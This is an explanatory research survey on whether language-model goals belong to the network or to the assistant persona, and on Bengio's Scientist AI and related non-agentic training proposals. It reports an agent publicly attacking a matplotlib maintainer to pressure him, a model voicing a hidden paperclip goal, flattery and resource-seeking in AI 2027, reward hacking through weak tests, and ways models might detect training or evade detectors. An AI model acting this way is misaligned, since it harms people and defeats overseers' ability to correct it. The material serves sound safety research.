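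Other traits have directions too. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found "persona vectors" for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up, and both prompts and training can move a model along them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps many characters by recording a model's activity as it plays each one. According to Marks and colleagues, the assistant sits at one end of an axis, close to helpful professionals, and pushing a model towards the other end can make it respond as if it were not an AI. The same axis exists in the base models, so post-training didn't create it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions, which simple probes could detect equally well in base and post-trained models.

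Some of the evidence is weaker because it can show correlation but not causation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) criticises a rival character account for measuring activity along persona vectors without intervening on them.

### What the model has read about AI

If the assistant is a character, text about AI in the training data should affect how it behaves, because the network represents the assistant as an AI. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Nothing in its post-training would plausibly reward that answer, but paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

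Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the effect directly by changing the pretraining data. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made the eventual assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. But Jose and Stastny cite work at OpenAI in which the effects of similar documents often didn't survive further post-training or extend to realistic tests. How long the influence lasts probably depends on how much training follows. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the worry that post-training may assemble the assistant from fragments of many speakers and so give it values that nobody intended.

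### Can the network view explain this too?

A network with its own aims could also change broadly after narrow training. If developers reward bad code, such a network has a reason to play whichever character earns the reward, and a generally malicious programmer may be the easiest one to play. The toxic persona feature would then be part of the character, and suppressing it would restore the earlier character without revealing the network's own aims. Those aims might also have changed broadly, if the network represents them with the same features it uses for characters.

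So emergent misalignment doesn't rule out the network view, but it makes that view less necessary. The character view explains the breadth of the change, the effect of permission and the reuse of old features without supposing a second set of aims. The network view is compatible with each of these results, but it wouldn't have led anyone to expect them. No test result could count against a version of the network view in which the aims never affect behaviour in any test.

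### Much more reinforcement learning

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why the assistant might remain the source of a model's goals. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already had, and reusing a character is an easier way to earn reward than building a new kind of agent. Both reasons could weaken. Networks that start with random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning without human examples, so their skill can't have come from simulated people. Enough post-training could produce something similar in a language model, especially on work unlike anything people do, such as running machinery in hundreds of factories at once. Marks and colleagues didn't have the impression that their theory became less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they hadn't measured this.

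A commenter who compared the theory with the scenario *AI 2027* expects the distinction between network and character to break down. In that scenario, training for results gradually distorts the assistant. It first learns to flatter people and gather resources in order to be helpful, and later does both without that reason. One of the authors asked whether the result would still descend from the assistant but no longer resemble any character in the pretraining text, much as mammals' forelimbs have diverged from one another. The commenter agreed. If so, heavy reinforcement learning could produce a dangerous agent without a hidden second agent forming.

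*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the character view but is still pessimistic. No training text contains a real superintelligence, so a model that reinforcement learning makes superintelligent has to extrapolate how its character would think, and the character may not develop as a good person would. One reply was that motives reinforced throughout training should mostly persist as the model becomes superintelligent. Another was that humans who enhanced their own intelligence would have no examples to follow either. The first reply gives some reason to expect continuity, but continuity would help little if training has been rewarding only the appearance of good motives.

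### A character with tools

A model can do the same harm whether its goals belong to the network or to the character it plays. Lynch and colleagues recount a real incident in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent responded by publishing a personal attack to pressure him.

Where the agency lies affects how people might prevent harm. If all of it belongs to the assistant, making the system safe means giving that character safe intentions. The assistant's faults should also be recognisable, such as ambition or resentment, and researchers can study how the network represents them in ordinary text. If the agency belongs to the network, a well-behaved assistant is much weaker evidence of safety. A router is an intermediate case, because each of its characters could pass an inspection while the switching between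 them served some other goal.

### What to look for inside

A goal that belonged to the network should have an internal representation that stays active while the model writes other characters or text with no character. Suppressing that representation should change what the model steers toward, and features for the assistant's personality shouldn't account for it.

Researchers have begun to study this by comparing models before and after post-training. Marks and colleagues cite studies that found some features only in the post-trained model, under 1% of the total in one case. Many of these features relate to refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. Nobody knows whether they extend the assistant character or belong to something else. Features inherited from pretraining may also be easier to interpret. If so, current methods would tend to miss the features that post-training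 adds, which are the ones that matter here.

Researchers could repeat the coin-flip experiment while pushing the model away from the assistant along the Assistant Axis. If the preference for "heads" came from the assistant's traits leaking into other text, it should shrink as those traits fade. If it persisted, the network view would gain some support. A commenter on *the persona selection model* proposed training a probe to detect when the assistant is lying, then applying it to a model that deceives by switching from Alice to Bob. If the probe missed the deception, monitoring the assistant's honesty wouldn't be enough. None of the studies discussed here reports either experiment.

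*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring which preferences persist when the character changes. It estimates how Gemma-3-27B ranks 500 tasks as its default assistant and under 15 other character prompts, then selects characters whose preferences differ measurably from the assistant's. Some preferences change with the character, as the character view predicts. Only preferences that stay fixed across all the characters could support the network view, and even those might just be tastes that the characters share.

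## Training meant to keep a predictor non-agentic, and the pressure against it

Researchers who can't tell whether a model's goals belong to the network or to the character could train a predictor in a way that encourages neither kind of goal. The most developed plan for this is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio and his research organisation LawZero.

### Recording who said what

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argued that both main stages of current training can give models unwanted goals. Imitating human writing can teach a model human drives, such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for getting results. They designed Scientist AI to avoid both problems.

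In the version described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), developers first sort the training text. They enter measurements, proofs and the results of running programs as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said it. For example, "Red is the best color" becomes the fact that a particular person said so. A story in which a robot begs to stay switched on would become a fact about what its author wrote.

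The trained network, the Predictor, takes a statement $y$ and some context $x$ and returns a single number, its estimate of

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $D_n$ is the sorted data and $P_0$ gives the probabilities before any data. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. A language model's probability for the same sentence would measure how likely someone is to write it. A popular myth should therefore get a high probability from a language model and a low one from the Predictor.

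Most of the data only record what people said, so the Predictor has to infer what is true. Whenever the data show that someone claimed X, the Predictor must be trained to treat "X is true" as one possible cause of the claim. If a thousand strangers report an earthquake, a real earthquake explains the reports better than a thousand separate mistakes. But people also copy each other's errors, and copying may then explain the reports just as well. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually be the better explanation, and say that this assumption needs testing.

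### Why no goals should form

The 2025 paper divides agency into intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness, and argues that the dangers of losing control require all three. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its actions are limited to giving probabilities and it is designed to have no goals. In this account, a goal is a preference between outcomes that the evidence doesn't justify. For example, a classifier has such a preference if its training gives one category double weight, but not if it is trained with ordinary log loss.

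Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it can't favour a Predictor because of what happens after people use its answers. Developers can't reward good outcomes or choose between two versions by how accurate each was after release. That rules out the kind of selection that taught some of Krueger and colleagues' learners to influence their own data. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it would have to rebuild any long-term plan each time.

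Bengio and colleagues illustrate the condition with a number $z$ that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The published forecast affects the move, and any forecast between ¼ and ¾ makes itself true. A Predictor could therefore steer the number while remaining perfectly accurate. Let $b(z)$ be the forecast probability of "up" minus one half. Up and down are mirror images here, so a Predictor that treats them alike must satisfy

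$$b(-z) = -b(z).$$

To steer towards 5, it would have to push upwards from both 3 and −3, which this equation forbids. It could still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The example shows how a training condition could exclude a goal, but it depends on the symmetry. It is hard to say what the mirror image of "the AI stays switched on" would be, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many useful symmetries exist in the real world.

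They also require only the training process to have this property, since any real Predictor will make lopsided errors. To deal with those, they prove a bound. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply that share by. Then

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C R.$$

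If $R$ is one in a million, the risk is at most one in a thousand when $C$ is 1,000, but when $C$ is a million the bound is 1, which is uninformative.

The proof takes only a few lines, but its result depends on the two numbers, and nobody can compute either. $R$ is especially hard to measure at the low losses that matter, because a random network almost never predicts well. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000.

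They offer that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the concern about a learned optimiser is that one mechanism could produce all 10,000 errors together. The argument therefore depends on training rarely building such a mechanism, and how often gradient descent does so is an open question for ordinary predictors too.

### What could still produce goals

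Bengio and colleagues list several ways that agency could return. One of the theories that the system uses to explain its data might contain a hidden agent. The 2025 design penalises such theories by halving a theory's starting probability for each extra bit of length. This resembles the earlier argument that a network with a hidden goal is less likely because it takes longer to describe. But the penalty applies only to theories, not to the neural network that estimates the probabilities, so a goal could sit in the network's weights without appearing in any theory. The 2026 paper accepts that the network may hold beliefs it can't express in words, and relies on the bound to cover an optimiser hidden there.

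Contradictory questions are another weak point. If the context $x$ is impossible, the conditional probability is 0/0. Training then does not constrain the answer, so something other than the evidence determines what the network says. The 2025 paper proposes detecting such questions and refusing them.

When a forecast can make itself true, several different forecasts may each be accurate if published, and the predictor is similarly free to choose among them. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested removing this freedom by asking the predictor about an imaginary world in which nobody acts on the answer. That makes the forecast less useful, because a bank's depositors, for example, need to know what will happen once they have read it. In the 2026 version, the Predictor can estimate the effects of its own forecast, and ordinary code chooses among the forecasts that would stay accurate once published,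 using written rules that people can audit.

The same code also works as a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the system withholds it. Small risks can still accumulate over many answers. Suppose a harm has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and each released answer raises its log-odds by 0.01. If the increases add up, the probability is about 1.5% after 500 answers. Bengio and colleagues say anyone deploying the system would have to check for this accumulation separately.

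Someone could also deliberately turn the Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what would achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result back to it.

### A design without a test

No published experiment shows that Scientist AI works. The 2026 paper specifies what sorting the data must achieve, but it gives no algorithm and leaves testing to later work. Only one of the papers that LawZero lists reports an experiment, and it used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues switched off some of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, during one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy.

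Some training methods switch off activity in just this way, so a model might be able to distinguish training from use without any clue in the text. A network that predicts well only to protect another goal could exploit that.

If developers could meet its conditions, Scientist AI would do more than next-token training to keep a predictor non-agentic. It would remove the reward for steering. It would also remove the simulated agents, because the Predictor estimates what the travel agent Marta would do instead of writing as Marta. It wouldn't remove internal search, which an accurate Predictor may need. A system that only returns probabilities, and sometimes withholds them, also can't do a job until someone builds more around it.

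### Asking for a document from a better world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes using an ordinary language model and choosing its prompts carefully. A prompt describes circumstances in which somebody would have written a useful document, such as a solution to a problem in AI safety, and the model predicts the document. People then read the prediction and decide what to do.

The main risk is that the model predicts the output of another AI. If the prompt describes a brilliant paper written several years from now, the most likely author may be a capable AI. If that AI had harmful aims, an accurate prediction would reproduce what the AI would have written, including any manipulation.

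The risk grows with the difficulty of the request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a 5% chance that a malign AI wrote the paper, and that such an AI would reach the required quality half of the time. If human authors reach it one time in ten, the chance that the AI wrote a paper of that quality is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 21\%.$$

If humans reach it only one time in a thousand, the chance is 96%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that, in general, asking for more means conditioning on something less likely, which adds to this risk. A prompt can also specify that things have gone well, but this helps mainly if the model assigns a low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing.

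The plan assumes that the network is a predictor, but doesn't prevent it from becoming an agent. The paper counts the possibility that the network is really a deceptive agent as a separate risk. The plan's safest requests are also the least valuable, because people could nearly have fulfilled them on their own.

### Checking for agency during training

In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Jozdien considered checking the network during training for an acceptability predicate, an idea from Evan Hubinger, who supervised the post. This is a property of how a model works internally, rather than how it behaves, that guarantees something deeper, such as the absence of deception. A good predicate would leave a margin for error, so that a model that briefly lost the property wouldn't immediately become dangerous.

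Jozdien first considered requiring the network to care only about its next prediction, but doubted that this left enough margin, since optimisers may lie close to predictors. A stricter check would require that the network not be an agent at all. Even then, a network that became an agent for a few training steps might plant a deceptive character in its world model, and the character might survive after training had removed the agent. The agent could plant the character only by influencing its own gradient, and later training might erase it. Jozdien suggested watching for unexpected jumps in the loss and returning to an earlier version of the network if they continued.

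His main objection was more basic: "How would we mechanistically incentivize something like non-agency?" Training can reward only what somebody can measure, and nobody could measure non-agency inside a network. A rough detector might make things worse, since gradient descent could lower the detector's score by changing the agency into a form the detector misses. Jozdien proposed starting from properties that training can reward and asking which of them would be enough. He also suggested deliberately turning a language model into an agent with reinforcement learning and recording what changes inside it. Current methods for comparing models make this more practical than it was in 2022.

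A perfect check would prevent agency by definition, but it could also make the network worse at prediction, depending on how "agency" is defined. If the term includes any ability to optimise, the check would forbid the look-ahead that helps a network predict chess moves and rhymes.

### Approving one step at a time

Some training methods let the model act but limit how far ahead its rewards reach. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call their version "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Their method rewards the model for a step if an overseer approves of it, and leaves the overseer to consider later consequences.

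Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step $t$ with everything that follows, while this method credits it only with its own reward $r_t$ and approval $a_t$:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k \qquad \text{against} \qquad G_t = r_t + a_t .$$

Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes. The program always passes weak tests but passes thorough ones only 60% of the time, so ordinary training favours weak tests. Suppose instead that a reviewer scores the tests when the model writes them, giving thorough tests 0.9 and weak ones 0.2. Training then favours thorough tests, because the reward for writing tests no longer depends on whether the program later passes them.

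Farquhar and colleagues tried the approach on this test-first method of writing software, on loan applications and in simple grid worlds, and concluded that it can reduce multi-step reward hacking.

This approach is a middle course because it allows agency but removes the training reward for schemes that the overseer wouldn't approve. The model can still pursue approval within a step, for instance by flattering the reviewer, and a loop of approved steps is an optimiser in the whole-system sense. The approach also removes the reward for good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise, so it loses some of the value of reinforcement learning on problems where people don't know the best method.

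### Why agents are hard to give up

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tool AIs both economically and in ability. As an example of the economic advantage, suppose a job has 100 steps and the AI needs one minute for each. If a person needs ten more minutes to check and carry out each step, the job takes 1,100 minutes instead of 100. An employer with a faster competitor has a strong reason to remove the person, even at some risk.

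Acting can make a system more capable, because it can choose what to learn next, test its guesses and find out what its own actions do, whereas a pure predictor has to work with the data it is given. Shrivastava and colleagues' terminal experiments support this, since outcome rewards made a model much better at its tasks but hardly improved its predictions.

The argument for keeping predictors non-agentic is that much of what people want from powerful AI is knowledge, and they can supply the goals themselves. Bengio and colleagues argue that even designing experiments doesn't require an agent. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment provides one bit of information about which is right, enough to decide between them, if they predict opposite results, and none if they predict the same result. A program can use a predictor's probabilities to rank experiments this way, and a person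 can choose which to run.

That is a good argument that non-agentic AI could be very useful, but it doesn't answer the economic argument. Once a program both ranks and runs the experiments, the whole system acts to gain information, and the 2025 paper warns that the system might then tamper with the sources of that information.

Laboratories are training AI to act without a person directing it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good with AI. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio called using untrusted AI to design the next generation the most "crazy, dangerous bet" now under way.

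The same demand has changed Bengio's own plans. He told Wiblin that the world wants agents, and that after the guardrail he intends to build an agentic Scientist AI. A program would query the Predictor for the probability that each action meets both the user's goal and a safety goal, then act on the results. He believes similar mathematics can give this agent the same kind of guarantee, but the 2026 paper leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work.

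The Predictor suits the market better as a guardrail, because companies could add it to agents they already sell. In *AI Safety* (2026), it fills this role by estimating the consequences of an agent's proposed actions, such as installing a software patch, alongside independent checks. But Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so the non-agentic Predictor would have to become more capable as the agents do.

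LawZero has raised about $35 million, but a full-scale model would cost billions. Bengio thinks Scientist AI could reuse most current techniques and might even be more capable than today's models. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, companies would be investing in it. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already do. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the present race might have more reason to gamble on a different method. Bengio found that plausible, but neither named a candidate.
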